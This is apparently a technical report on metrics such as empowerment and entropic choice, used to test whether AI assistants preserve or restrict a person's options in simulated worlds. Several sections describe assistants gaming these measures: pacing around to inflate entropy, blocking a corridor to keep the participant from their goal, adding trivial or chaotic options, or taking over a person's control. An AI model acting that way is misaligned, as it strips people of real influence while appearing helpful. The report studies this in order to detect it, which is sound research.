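# Measuring whether AI agents preserve or restrict human choices in simulated environments

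## What a simulated test of human choice consists of

A simulated test of human choice is a software experiment that measures how an AI agent affects the options of a person who shares an environment with it. The environment is usually small, such as a grid of squares with boxes in the way, a video game, a code editor, or a set of invented shops with inboxes and phone lines. The *participant* is the human in the environment, either a real person at a keyboard or a simulated stand-in. The *assistant* is the AI agent being tested. The experiment compares how many options the participant has with this assistant and with a different one, and how much effect the participant's own actions have in each case.

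Task success measures whether, or how fast, the participant's current goal is reached, regardless of who achieves it, so it can't show whether an agent preserved the participant's choices. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who wants to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot can move the objects aside so the person can walk, or it can carry the person to the far end. Both approaches score the same on arrival, and carrying may well be faster. They differ in what else the person could have done, such as turning back or leaving by a side door.

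People value options even when they have no present use for them. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, observe that most of us would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when we have no bottle to open. A score that measures only progress toward a person's current goal would give that corkscrew no value.

Scores that come closer to the experience of the *user* (the participant whom the assistant serves) have troubles of their own. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, studied assistants that suggest code to a programmer. A suggestion can look good, win acceptance and introduce a bug. The share of working programs can also mislead, since it may go up because the programmer gave up on the suggestions and solved the problem alone. Approval is no safer. An analysis of real conversations with AI assistants, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), found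 that interactions with more potential to disempower the user got higher approval ratings. ("Disempower" there is a judgement about conversations, and differs from the measured loss for which later sections reserve the word.)

Much of this work is motivated by the worry that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and states in small steps, without any sudden takeover, as AI replaces human labour and judgement. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen and calls for research that estimates how far such a loss has gone. A test in a five-by-five grid can't measure this loss across an economy, but it can measure how much influence one person loses to one assistant under conditions that the experimenter controls.

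### The parts of a test

Most of these tests are modeled as a Markov decision process, or as a Markov game when several parties act. The model has a set of states, a set of actions for each party, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and the actions just taken. Earlier events affect these probabilities only if the present state includes information about them.

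A *state* describes the whole situation at one step. In Ellis and colleagues' code editor, it is the text of the program so far. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses Disempower-Grid, a suite of small grids in which a state records where everyone stands, where the boxes are and what the goals are. The grids also include a *bystander*, a participant the assistant does not serve. *Actions* are what each party can do in a state. In the grids, the assistant moves boxes and the others walk. In the code editor, the assistant proposes a continuation, and the programmer accepts or rejects it and then types something, or declares the program finished.

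A simulated test represents the assistant's effect on human choice in its *transition rule*, which gives the probability of each next state. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) start with a rule that depends on the present state, the human's action and the assistant's action. They then fix how the assistant behaves and average over its actions. This produces a table of the probability of each next state for every combination of present state and human action. The probabilities in the table depend on how the assistant behaves, and many measures of choice are calculated from them.

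A *goal* is something the participant may want. Most simply, it is a set of states, such as those in which the participant is standing on a particular square or has a program that passes its tests. Some goals concern the whole path. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention "never enter the room", which cannot be checked from a single state unless that state records the history. A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which a party picks an action in each state. The participant's policy depends on both the state and the goal, but the assistant's policy usually cannot depend on the goal because the designers hide it from the assistant.

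The *horizon* is the number of steps ahead over which the experimenter computes options or influence. Yang and colleagues run episodes of 50 steps but compute influence over three, so a blocked passage five squares away doesn't change the measured influence until the participant gets near it. They partly compensate by repeating the measurement at every step. A longer horizon would detect the blockage sooner but take more computation, because the number of possible action sequences multiplies with each added step.

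The assistant may be a fixed script, a policy learned by trial and error, or a language model with tools. The experimenter may measure something other than what the assistant learned to maximise. Yang and colleagues trained their assistant to act only for the user, and studied the bystander's influence purely as a side effect.

### Who plays the participant

The simplest simulated human is a script. In the grid experiments of Du and colleagues, it moves greedily towards the goal and cannot move the blocks in its way. Yang and colleagues use A*, a standard algorithm that plans a shortest route. Scripts need little computing power and behave consistently, but they are far more single-minded than people.

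Du and colleagues also built clumsier stand-ins. For Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft between two flags, they trained a skilled pilot and then impaired it in four ways. One version does nothing, another repeats its previous action with probability 0.85, and a third takes a wrong action with probability 0.3. The fourth steers left and right but never fires the main thruster. Each flew with an assistant, called the copilot, that could override its controls. Whether a kind of assistance helps can depend on the pilot, even when the test measures only task success, which is easier to measure than choice. With copilots that had learned from the game's own reward, the pilot that repeats itself landed 38.4% of the time at best, against 11.9% alone. The pilot that makes wrong moves did slightly worse with such a copilot than without one, landing 8.5% of the time against 11.6%.

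A language model can play the participant when the role requires reading and typing. Ellis and colleagues used Gemma-3-27B-it, an open model from Google, as the programmer, with at most ten tokens (word fragments) per turn and 50 rounds per problem. Because the result might be specific to that model, they repeated the test with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the programmer, and their assistant again led in the share of working programs.

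*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) fixes the user's intent for each task before any run. The simulated user answers the assistant's questions from that intent alone, for at most two rounds in conversations and five in web errands. This keeps the simulated user from inventing wishes partway through, but it also rules out a change of mind, which is much of the reason people want options.

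Some tests have also used real people, 20 in Lunar Lander and 18 in the code editor. They make their own kinds of mistakes and can say afterwards how much control they felt. But they also learn during the test and can't be reset to an earlier state.

### Running the same moment twice

Studies with people have to work around that last problem. Du and colleagues gave each player 25 practice games and then 50 with each of two copilots. They varied which copilot came first because players improve as they play. Ellis and colleagues had programmers work alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. These precautions even out differences on average, but researchers still cannot tell what one player would have got by pressing a different key at a particular moment.

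A simulator can restore a state exactly and run it forward again with one thing changed. If only the assistant changes, any systematic difference in the participant's prospects comes from the assistant. Yang and colleagues compare a trained assistant with one that acts at random, in the same environment and with the same policies for the user and bystander. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* compares three configurations of language-model assistants in the same simulated world, with the same tools and budgets.

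The experimenter can also keep the assistant the same and change what the participant does. Yang and colleagues give the example of a bystander whose different actions lead to different futures with the random assistant but to the same future with the trained one. A log of a single run would record only one action and one outcome, so nobody could tell from it whether another action would have led to the same outcome. The experimenter can vary the goal in the same way. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ask how likely the person would be to attain each candidate goal if they pursued it, though in any actual run the person pursues only one. If the environment or the assistant acts partly at random, the experimenter has to repeat each version many times, because a single replay proves little.

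Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that results computed for a model of a human apply to the actual human only as far as the model is accurate. Yang and colleagues hold their participants' policies fixed and acknowledge that real people might respond differently after an assistant repeatedly got in their way. For example, someone who keeps finding a corridor blocked may take another route or complain to the robot's owner.

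### Uncertainty and influence in bits

Several measures in this field come from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s. Readers need to know only two quantities to follow them.

*Entropy* is the average uncertainty about an outcome. If outcome x has probability p(x), the entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes and the base-2 logarithm makes the unit the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, as much as two fair coins. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47 bits, since a guess of "heads" is usually right, and a coin with two heads has none.

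*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowledge of one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

The last term, the conditional entropy, is the average uncertainty left about Y once X is known. Suppose a participant lays a coin on a tray, heads up half the time and tails up half the time, and a screen then shows a picture of heads or tails. X is the side the participant chose and Y is the picture. The conditional entropy depends on how the screen works.

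| How the screen works | Uncertainty about the picture | Uncertainty left once the coin is known | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the coin | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Copies the coin nine times in ten, otherwise shows the other side | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Always shows the other side | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Picks heads or tails at random | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Always shows heads | 0 | 0 | 0 |

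The picture on the random screen varies a lot, but none of that variation comes from the participant. The screen that always shows the other side scores as high as one that copies the coin faithfully, because mutual information measures how much the picture depends on the coin, not whether the participant gets the picture they wanted.

Mutual information also depends on how the participant behaves. If the participant always lays the coin heads up, mutual information is zero even if the screen copies the coin perfectly, because there is no variation to pass on. Empowerment, covered in a later section, removes this dependence by taking the largest mutual information over all the ways the participant could act.

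Mutual information measures association, so it does not by itself show that a participant's action influenced what followed. In data from ordinary use, a third factor may have driven both. The experimenter can rule this out in a replay by setting the action with an independent random draw and then running the environment forward. Any association between the action and what follows is then caused by the action.

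### Four buttons and four assistants

The rest of this report uses one small example. A participant stands in a hall with four buttons, one for each of the rooms A, B, C and D. The participant presses one button, and the episode ends. The environment has five states (the hall and the rooms), four actions and a horizon of one step. The participant's policy is to press the button for the room they want.

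Four assistants can run the building. The *Idle* assistant does nothing, which leaves doors A and B open and doors C and D stuck, so a participant who presses C or D stays in the hall. The *Opener* opens all four doors. Whatever the participant presses, the *Carrier* takes them to room A, and the *Shuffler* takes them to one of the four rooms, chosen with equal probability. The Opener and the Carrier are simplified versions of Du and colleagues' two hallway robots.

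| Assistant | Press A | Press B | Press C | Press D | Task success, participant wants A | Task success, participant equally likely to want any room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | A | B | hall | hall | 100% | 50% |
| Opener | A | B | C | D | 100% | 100% |
| Carrier | A | A | A | A | 100% | 25% |
| Shuffler | random room | random room | random room | random room | 25% | 25% |

Du and colleagues describe a similar scene, but one door is too narrow for the person and two lead to the same place, so opening every door gives the person fewer options than the number of doors suggests. Here every door is wide enough and leads to a different room, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Researchers also use one-step worlds. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ran their main simulation on 50,000 randomly generated ones, each with eight actions and five possible outcomes.

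When a participant wants A, the first three assistants all score 100% on task success. This includes the Carrier, even though the participant could have leaned on the panel by accident and still arrived in A. An evaluator who recruited only people who wanted A would have no reason to prefer the Opener.

Testing with a range of goals helps. The last column averages success over the four rooms, and the Opener is now clearly ahead. The Idle assistant scores 50% because participants get the room they want in two of the four cases. But the Carrier and the Shuffler tie at 25%, although the Carrier can deliver only room A and the Shuffler can deliver any room. The averages, and therefore the ranking, also depend on what people are assumed to want. A participant who wants C never gets there with the Idle assistant, but does a quarter of the time with the Shuffler. The Shuffler therefore has the higher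 task success for this participant, even though pressing C makes no difference to where they end up.

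## Counting the states a person can still reach

To average task success over several goals, an evaluator needs a list of goals and a guess at how likely each one is. Counting the states a participant could still end up in requires neither. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, built assistants on this idea. They wanted an assistant that could help without knowing what the participant was after, and they reasoned that a participant with more states within reach is more likely to find a good one among them, whatever the goal turns out to be. Their assistant looks for the policy that maximises

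Σ γᵗ C(sₜ),

where C(sₜ) is the participant's choice in the state at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later choice count for less. They proposed three ways to calculate C.

### Discrete, entropic and immediate choice

The calculation starts from the participant's present state sₜ and policy π, which together give a probability for each possible value of Sₜ₊ₙ, the participant's state n steps later. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the participant is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning the participant is more likely to choose better actions but may choose any action.

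*Discrete choice* is the number of states with a positive probability:

DCₙ(sₜ) = |{s : P(Sₜ₊ₙ = s | π, sₜ) > 0}|.

On an open grid, a participant who can step in four directions or stand still can reach 5 states within one step, 13 within two and 25 within three. These counts are the participant's discrete choice at each horizon. They are easy to interpret, but a large environment has too many states to list. Counting also gives a state reached once in a million runs the same weight as one reached in half of all runs.

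*Entropic choice* takes the probabilities into account by using the entropy of the later state:

ECₙ(sₜ) = H(Sₜ₊ₙ | π, sₜ).

Rare states add very little to entropic choice. Entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes, so entropic choice is never more than log₂ of discrete choice, and the two are equal when all the reachable states are equally likely. An experimenter can estimate entropic choice from sampled runs without listing every state. Suppes (1996) had already argued, in *The nature and measurement of freedom*, that freedom and uncertainty are inseparable, and had proposed measuring freedom by the entropy rate of a process, roughly the new uncertainty it produces per step.

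*Immediate choice* ignores later states and takes the entropy of the participant's next action:

IC(sₜ) = H(π(a | sₜ)).

Immediate choice equals entropic choice when the horizon is one step, each action has a definite result, and no two actions lead to the same next state. The probability of each next state is then the probability of the action that leads to it, so the two entropies are the same. Walking on an empty grid fits these assumptions well. Franzmeyer and colleagues accept that the assumptions often fail in more complicated settings, but defend immediate choice as a substitute that needs little computation and worked in practice.

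A further problem appears once an assistant shares the environment, because the state then includes the assistant's own position. Suppose the assistant wanders about and is equally likely to end up on any of eight squares. That adds 3 bits to the entropy of the state, although the participant has gained nothing. An assistant that maximised this entropy could score well by pacing up and down. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore condition on the assistant's actions over the same steps:

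ECₙ(sₜ) = H(Sₜ₊ₙ | assistant's actions, π, sₜ).

By the chain rule for entropy, this equals the joint entropy of the later state and the assistant's actions, minus the entropy of the assistant's actions alone. The subtraction removes the 3 bits because the assistant's moves determine its position. Immediate choice doesn't need this correction if both parties act at the same time, because the assistant's action then provides no information about the participant's action beyond what the state already provides.

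### What the trained assistants did

Franzmeyer and colleagues began with small grids. In the Door grid, the participant's way was blocked by a door that the assistant could operate. An assistant rewarded only for how much choice the participant had learned to open it. The measure was meant to produce this behaviour, since the participant cannot reach any state behind a closed door.

The Dead End grid was a harder case. The participant's goal lay at the end of a corridor, where there were few places to go. With a short horizon, the assistant blocked the corridor and kept the participant away from the goal.

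This can happen, for example, in a room five squares by five, with a corridor five squares long and one square wide leading off the middle of one wall. The participant can step or stand still.

| Where the participant is | States within 2 steps | States within 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the room, corridor open | 13 | 30 |
| Middle of the room, corridor shut | 13 | 25 |
| Far end of the corridor | 3 | 28 |

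At a horizon of two steps, an assistant can shut the corridor while the participant stands in the middle of the room without reducing the number of states the participant can reach. Doing so also prevents that number from falling from 13 to 3 if the participant later walks to the far end. At a horizon of ten steps, shutting the corridor reduces the count by five, whereas walking to the far end reduces it by only two, because the participant has time to come back. The longer horizon removes the advantage of shutting the corridor in this layout, but the assistant still doesn't take the goal into account. If the corridor were 20 squares long, a participant at its far end could reach only 11 states within ten steps, and the assistant would again score higher by keeping the participant in the room.

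In larger environments, Franzmeyer and colleagues checked whether a participant's immediate choice rises when its partner is helpful. In level-based foraging, two agents collect apples on a grid and must work together on the same apple. The participant's immediate choice was higher with a cooperative partner than with one that acted at random. In Tag, pursuers chase the participant, and a partner can protect it by getting in their way. Immediate choice was again higher with the cooperative partner.

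The difference makes sense for Tag. A participant with a pursuer close behind may have only one good direction to run, so its next action is easy to predict. When a partner holds the pursuer off, several directions become acceptable and the entropy rises. But a random partner and a cooperative one behave very differently, so almost any measure of how well the participant is doing might distinguish them. The comparison doesn't include a partner that gets the participant what it wants by taking over.

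Franzmeyer and colleagues also report that assistants trained only to increase a participant's choices did about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better. They measured this by how well the participant did at its own task, so the result shows that increasing choice can help participants succeed. It is weaker evidence that participants had more say in what happened.

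### The four doors

We can check the measures by hand in the building with four buttons. We assume the participant presses each button with probability ¼ and, for now, leave out the conditioning on the assistant's actions.

| Assistant | Reachable states | Discrete choice | Entropic choice | Immediate choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | A, B, hall | 3 | 1.5 bits | 2 bits |
| Opener | A, B, C, D | 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
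| Carrier | A | 1 | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Shuffler | A, B, C, D | 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits |

With the Idle assistant, the participant stays in the hall half the time and reaches A and B a quarter of the time each, which gives ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. This is slightly below log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, because the three states are not equally likely.

Discrete and entropic choice both rank the Opener well ahead of the Carrier without any information about what the participant wanted. Task success could not do this for a participant who wanted A. Immediate choice also fails to do it, because it depends only on the presses, which are the same in all four rows. The Carrier completely violates the assumption that different actions lead to different states, since all four actions lead to room A.

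The Shuffler ties with the Opener on every measure in the table. With the Opener, the participant ends up in C by pressing C, while with the Shuffler they end up in C a quarter of the time, whichever button they press. Both the count and the entropy describe where the participant may be later, regardless of whether their action affected the outcome. Yang and colleagues make the same objection to measures based on reachability, including relative reachability, a penalty on side effects discussed in a later section. An assistant can reduce the influence of someone's actions while every state stays accessible, and such measures would not change. They also point out that the choice measure of Franzmeyer and colleagues is simpler to compute than empowerment because it uses the other agent's states but not their actions.

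It might seem that conditioning on the assistant's actions solves this, since it subtracts the randomness that the assistant puts in. Whether it does depends on how the Shuffler works inside:

| How the Shuffler produces a random room | Entropic choice, given the assistant's action |
|---|---|
| It draws a room and takes the participant there | 0 bits |
| It draws a random wiring that links each button to a different room | 2 bits |
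| It switches on a machine that draws the room | 2 bits |

When the assistant draws the room itself, anyone who knows its action knows where the participant will be, so no uncertainty is left. When it rewires the buttons, anyone who knows its action knows the wiring, but the room still depends on the button press, so the full 2 bits remain. With the machine, the assistant only flips a switch, and the randomness counts as part of the environment.

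These three buildings are identical to a participant who can't see the wiring or the machine, because each button leads to each room a quarter of the time. A measure of that participant's choice shouldn't jump from 0 to 2 bits just because an engineer moved the random draw from one component to another. Franzmeyer and colleagues introduced the conditioning to stop the assistant from earning credit for its own movements, and it does that, but it can't establish in general that the participant decides the outcome.

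### Options that make no difference

In a variant of the Carrier, every button still takes the participant to room A, but each one also sets a wall clock to a different time: one, two, three or four o'clock. If the description of the state includes the clock, there are four reachable states and 2 bits of entropy, the same as with the Opener. This is a different fault from the Shuffler's, because the participant does control the clock, but almost nobody would accept a choice of four clock times in exchange for the other three rooms.

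*Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* (2023), an anonymous hackathon paper, argues that the number of states a person can reach can rise without giving them more power. Someone who received a million new ways to make themselves suffer would have no more power than before, because they would never use them. An assistant could also offer a person astronomically many ways to rearrange the grains of sand in a desert. An assistant that maximises the count has an incentive to look for such options, since they may be much easier to produce than good ones.

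Economists met the problem earlier, when they tried to rank sets of options by the freedom they offer. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that anyone who accepts three plausible axioms must rank sets by the number of options they contain, a rule they themselves called naive. The axioms are that all sets with only one option offer equal freedom, that a set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone, and that adding the same option to two sets that both lack it doesn't change their ranking.

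When states include a clock reading, these axioms imply that a choice between two rooms offers exactly as much freedom as a choice between two clock readings in one room. A set containing only room B and a set containing only room A at one o'clock offer equal freedom, because each has one option. If room A at two o'clock is added to both, the last axiom requires them to remain equal. Anyone who finds this absurd has to give up an axiom. The last one is the natural candidate, because how much an option adds seems to depend on which options are already in the set.

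The count also depends on how finely the modeller describes the environment. If the programmer leaves the clock out of the state, the clock-equipped Carrier gets a score of 1. If the programmer includes it, the same building gets a score of 4. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) rejects a close relative of the reachable-state count for this reason. It bases its measure of power on goals, but does not treat each single final state as a goal because the resulting set would not behave well when someone refines the model of the world. In a five-by-five grid, the experimenter can keep the description coarse by hand. In a code editor, every change to a space makes a new state, so a raw count would consist mostly of trivial variants.

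One repair would be to decide which options should count. Gustafsson, in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, argues that if freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake, then a set of options offers some of that value whenever rational people may differ over which option is best. The four rooms meet this condition, but a set in which one option is plainly best and all the others are ways to suffer does not. Clock readings are a less clear case, since a rational person might conceivably prefer one reading to another.

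*Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* goes another way and replaces the count with a question about aims: if a person set out to get something, how well would they do? The paper represents each possible aim by a utility function U, a rule that assigns a value to every outcome, and gives each U a probability p(U) of being what the person turns out to want. The measure is then

Σ p(U) × (expected value of U when the person tries to maximise U).

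Utilities allow partial credit, so a person who misses the exact target but reaches something nearly as good scores nearly as high. The measure also accounts for whether a person can reach a state on purpose. Someone who has never learned to solve a Rubik's cube could in principle turn it into any of its arrangements, and a count would include them all. In a chaotic system, such as three stars orbiting one another, a small push can lead to many distant states, but nobody can choose which. An assistant could therefore inflate a count by making the world more chaotic, much as the Shuffler does, but it would gain nothing under the new measure because chaos doesn't help anyone reach a chosen state.

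In the doors example, if the person is equally likely to want each room, the measure equals the average task success in the earlier table. The clock adds nothing to it as long as no U depends on the time. The measure therefore avoids the problem of trivial variants, but it needs a list of likely aims, which counting states was supposed to make unnecessary. For now, the paper suggests using a wide and nearly uniform spread of aims, and it acknowledges that an AI might influence which of them people end up with.

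Keeping several rooms reachable can be worth more to a participant than being taken to the room with the best average value. Suppose everyone rates room A at 0.6, and one of B, C and D will turn out to be worth 1 to the participant and the other two nothing. An assistant that maximised average value today would carry the participant to A, since each of the other rooms averages only a third. But if the participant will soon find out which room they need, keeping the doors open is worth 1, because they can then go to that room.

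The paper illustrates the point with a version of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get a box permanently stuck. Each box has to go to a target of its own colour, and in half of the episodes the colour of some boxes stays hidden for the first two steps. A small trained agent stopped in front of a box whose colour was hidden and waited to see it. In a second layout, which the paper's author played by hand, a helper can push a box into a large room or into a corridor. The human could later put the box in eight different places in the room but in only two or three in the corridor, so a count favours the room, even though the targets are in the corridor. These demonstrations cover only a few layouts, and the trained agent had no human to assist. They show that the two measures can disagree, but not how well an assistant built on the alternative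 would serve people.

### A person who knows what they want

Immediate choice is high when the participant's next action is hard to predict, so people who know what they want tend to score low. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) notes that a policy aimed at a particular goal typically has low entropy, and has zero entropy if the person is fully rational.

Suppose a participant in the building wants to reach C and has learned how each assistant behaves. Reaching C has a value of 1, and any other result has a value of 0. A Boltzmann-rational participant presses button a with a probability proportional to exp(β × the expected value of a), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. With β = 3.3 and the Opener in charge, the participant presses C about 90% of the time and the remaining buttons equally often. With the other three assistants, no button is better than any other,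 so the participant presses all four equally often.

| Assistant | Arrives in C | Entropic choice | Immediate choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0% | 1.5 bits | 2 bits |
| Opener | 90% | 0.63 bits | 0.63 bits |
| Carrier | 0% | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Shuffler | 25% | 2 bits | 2 bits |

The Opener now has the lowest immediate choice of the four, although it is the only assistant that makes pressing C matter. Entropic choice also ranks it below the Idle assistant and the Shuffler, because that measure too depends on how the participant acts. The ranking by discrete choice does not change, but only because a Boltzmann-rational participant occasionally presses every button. If the participant were fully rational and always pressed C, discrete choice would be 1 with either the Opener or the Carrier, and 4 with the Shuffler.

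The results from Tag look better because danger in a chase tends to leave one good action, so protecting the participant makes them less predictable. In the building, a bad assistant also makes the participant less predictable, by leaving no button better than another. The entropy of the next action can't distinguish these cases on its own, because it is high both when several actions are equally good and when all of them are equally useless.

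The experimenter can avoid part of the problem by replacing the participant's presses with uniformly random ones, as in the earlier table. Entropic choice then no longer falls when the participant becomes more decided, and the Opener again scores higher than the Idle assistant and the Carrier. Immediate choice becomes useless because it is always 2 bits. The Shuffler still ties with the Opener because the calculation doesn't measure whether different presses lead to different rooms.

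## Measuring how far a person's own actions decide the outcome

The Opener and the Shuffler score the same when an experimenter counts rooms, but they differ when the experimenter measures how well the button press predicts the room. With the Opener, the room can be known from the button the participant pressed, while with the Shuffler, the room is unrelated to the press. If the participant presses each button a quarter of the time, the mutual information between press and room is 2 bits for the Opener and 0 for the Shuffler.

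Mutual information still depends on how the participant happens to press. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, removed this dependence by taking the largest value over all ways of acting. They called the result *empowerment*:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s).

Here s is the present state, A is the sequence of the participant's next n actions, and S′ is the state n steps later. The maximum is over all probability distributions from which the participant could draw A. In communication engineering, this quantity is called channel capacity, the most information that a noisy channel can carry. In this case the actions are the messages, and the environment, including the assistant, is the channel.

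| Assistant | Mutual information, all buttons equally likely | Empowerment | Presses that attain the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.5 bits | 1.585 bits | A and B a third of the time each, C or D the remaining third |
| Opener | 2 bits | 2 bits | all four equally often |
| Carrier | 0 bits | 0 bits | any |
| Shuffler | 0 bits | 0 bits | any |

The maximisation matters only for the Idle assistant. C and D both leave the participant in the hall, so pressing every button equally often produces that result half the time. Treating C and D as a single button makes the three possible results equally likely and raises the mutual information to log₂ 3.

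Klyubin and colleagues stress that empowerment describes what someone could do, which usually differs from what they actually do. A person with a hundred possible actions has no control if they perceive the same result whichever one they take.

When nothing in the environment is random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the participant can reach. On an open grid, Klyubin and colleagues count 2n² + 2n + 1 squares within n steps. This gives the 5, 13 and 25 squares of the previous section, and 61 squares, or 5.93 bits, at five steps. In such a grid, empowerment gives an experimenter no more information than a count of the squares reachable through all possible actions. The two measures differ when chance or an unpredictable assistant also affects the result of the participant's actions.

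### What the participant can perceive

In the original definition, S′ contains only what the person or robot can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues show the effect of this limit by adding a box to the grid. If the participant can push the box and see it, five-step empowerment rises from 5.93 bits far from the box to as much as 7.79 bits close to it, because different routes to the same square leave the box in different places. If the participant can push the box but not see it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. Salge and colleagues note that the participant's actions produce the same situations in both cases, but the participant can tell them apart only when it can see the box.

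An assistant could therefore lower someone's empowerment just by hiding the results of their actions. The calculation will show this drop only if S′ represents what the participant perceives rather than the full state of the simulator.

Empowerment also depends on what the participant knows before acting. One version of the Shuffler drew a random wiring for the buttons, which raised entropic choice from 0 to 2 bits. Empowerment stays at 0 for a participant who can't see the wiring, because the experimenter averages over the assistant's actions first. A wall diagram of the current wiring, or labels the assistant put on the buttons, would give the participant the full 2 bits, because they could find the button for C before pressing anything. Salge and colleagues report more generally that people who don't know which situation they are in never have more empowerment than the average for people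 who do.

Much of the early work used *open-loop* empowerment, in which the participant chooses the whole action sequence in advance. If the diagram appeared only after the first of two steps, an open-loop calculation that recorded only the final room would still give 0 bits, even though a real person would read the diagram before pressing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the *closed-loop* version, in which each action may depend on everything that has happened so far. Salge and colleagues expected the two versions to differ little in most scenarios and the closed-loop version to need much more computation. But the open-loop figure can leave out most of the benefit of an assistant that works by informing people.

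### The influence a participant uses

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, dropped the maximisation. Their *effective empowerment* is the mutual information under the participant's actual way of acting, added up over an episode:

E[ Σ γᵗ I(Aₜ; S⁺ | Sₜ) ].

Aₜ is the participant's action at step t. S⁺ is a state a random number of steps later, with near states more likely than distant ones. When γ is 0.9, the gap averages ten steps. The change was made for a practical reason. An assistant that learns alongside a person has records only of how the person behaves now, not of the more powerful ways they could behave.

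Without the maximisation, the result depends on who presses the buttons. The next table compares a participant who always presses A, the previous section's Boltzmann-rational participant, who wants C, and a group of participants who want the four rooms equally often and always press the button for the room they want.

| Assistant | Always presses A | Wants C, makes some mistakes | Group with mixed goals | Empowerment |
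|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 bits | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits | 1.585 bits |
| Opener | 0 bits | 0.63 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Carrier | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Shuffler | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

A participant who always presses A has zero effective empowerment with every assistant, so an experiment with them can't detect any loss. The participant who wants C has less effective empowerment with the Opener than with the Idle assistant, because they press predictably only when pressing C works. Their entropic choice was lower with the Opener too. An evaluator who ranked assistants by this participant's effective empowerment would choose the one that never lets them reach C.

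Experimenters who report effective empowerment therefore have to state how they sampled the participant's actions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that effective empowerment can never exceed empowerment, because empowerment is the maximum over all the ways the participant could behave, including the way they actually do. They also prove that a participant who pursues a known goal without randomness contributes no mutual information. In the mixed group, all 2 bits with the Opener come from differences between people's goals. To measure effective empowerment when participants pursue their goals without randomness, the experimenter has to vary the goal from run to run.

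Even then, the two measures often disagree. In the 50,000 random one-step worlds of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, average empowerment was 0.585 bits. Participants who always chose the best action for their goal, with all goals equally likely, used 0.497 bits of it. The worlds were in groups of 50, and the same world ranked first on both measures in only 57.8% of the groups. This was a favourable test, since every possible outcome was also a possible goal.

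Effective empowerment can also overstate a person's influence if the experimenter calculates it from ordinary behaviour. Imagine an assistant that disconnects the buttons, reads each participant's diary and carries the participant to the room they have booked. Participants press the button for that room anyway. The recorded presses match the rooms perfectly, so if the state doesn't include the diary, the mutual information is 2 bits, although pressing a different button would have changed nothing. In a simulator, the experimenter can replace the presses with independent random draws, and the figure drops to 0. Empowerment avoids the mistake if the experimenter builds its table of probabilities by setting the actions, as Salge and colleagues require.

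Myers and colleagues also prove a link between effective empowerment and how well people do. They assume that the participant is Boltzmann-rational, that every state remains within reach, and that no state is more likely than another to be one the participant values. For a sufficiently long horizon, they then show that

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward,

where β is the participant's rationality, e is about 2.718, and the reward is averaged over everything the participant might want. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees a certain amount of reward under these assumptions. The proof uses a limit in which the present action no longer affects where the participant ends up. The two still go together in that limit because both depend on what the participant wants, much as in the diary example. The theorem is better evidence that effective empowerment tracks reward than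 that it tracks control.

### Calculating empowerment from a table

For a small environment, experimenters can calculate empowerment with the *Blahut–Arimoto algorithm*, which dates from 1972. It needs a table of the probability of each later state after each action or action sequence. The calculation starts by giving all actions the same probability. For each action a, it then works out how much the results of that action differ from the average results:

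d(a) = Σ p(s′ | a) log₂ [ p(s′ | a) / p(s′) ],

where p(s′) is the probability of s′ averaged over the actions. Next it multiplies the probability of each action by 2 to the power d(a) and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. It repeats these steps until the average of d(a) stops changing, and that average is the empowerment.

With the Idle assistant, the calculation takes one round. At the start, d is 2 for A and B and 1 for C and D, so the average is 1.5 bits. Multiplication changes the four probabilities from ¼ each to 1, 1, ½ and ½, and rescaling gives ⅓, ⅓, ⅙ and ⅙. Every action now has d = log₂ 3, so the result is about 1.585 bits. Every action must start with a probability above zero, because multiplication can't raise a probability of zero.

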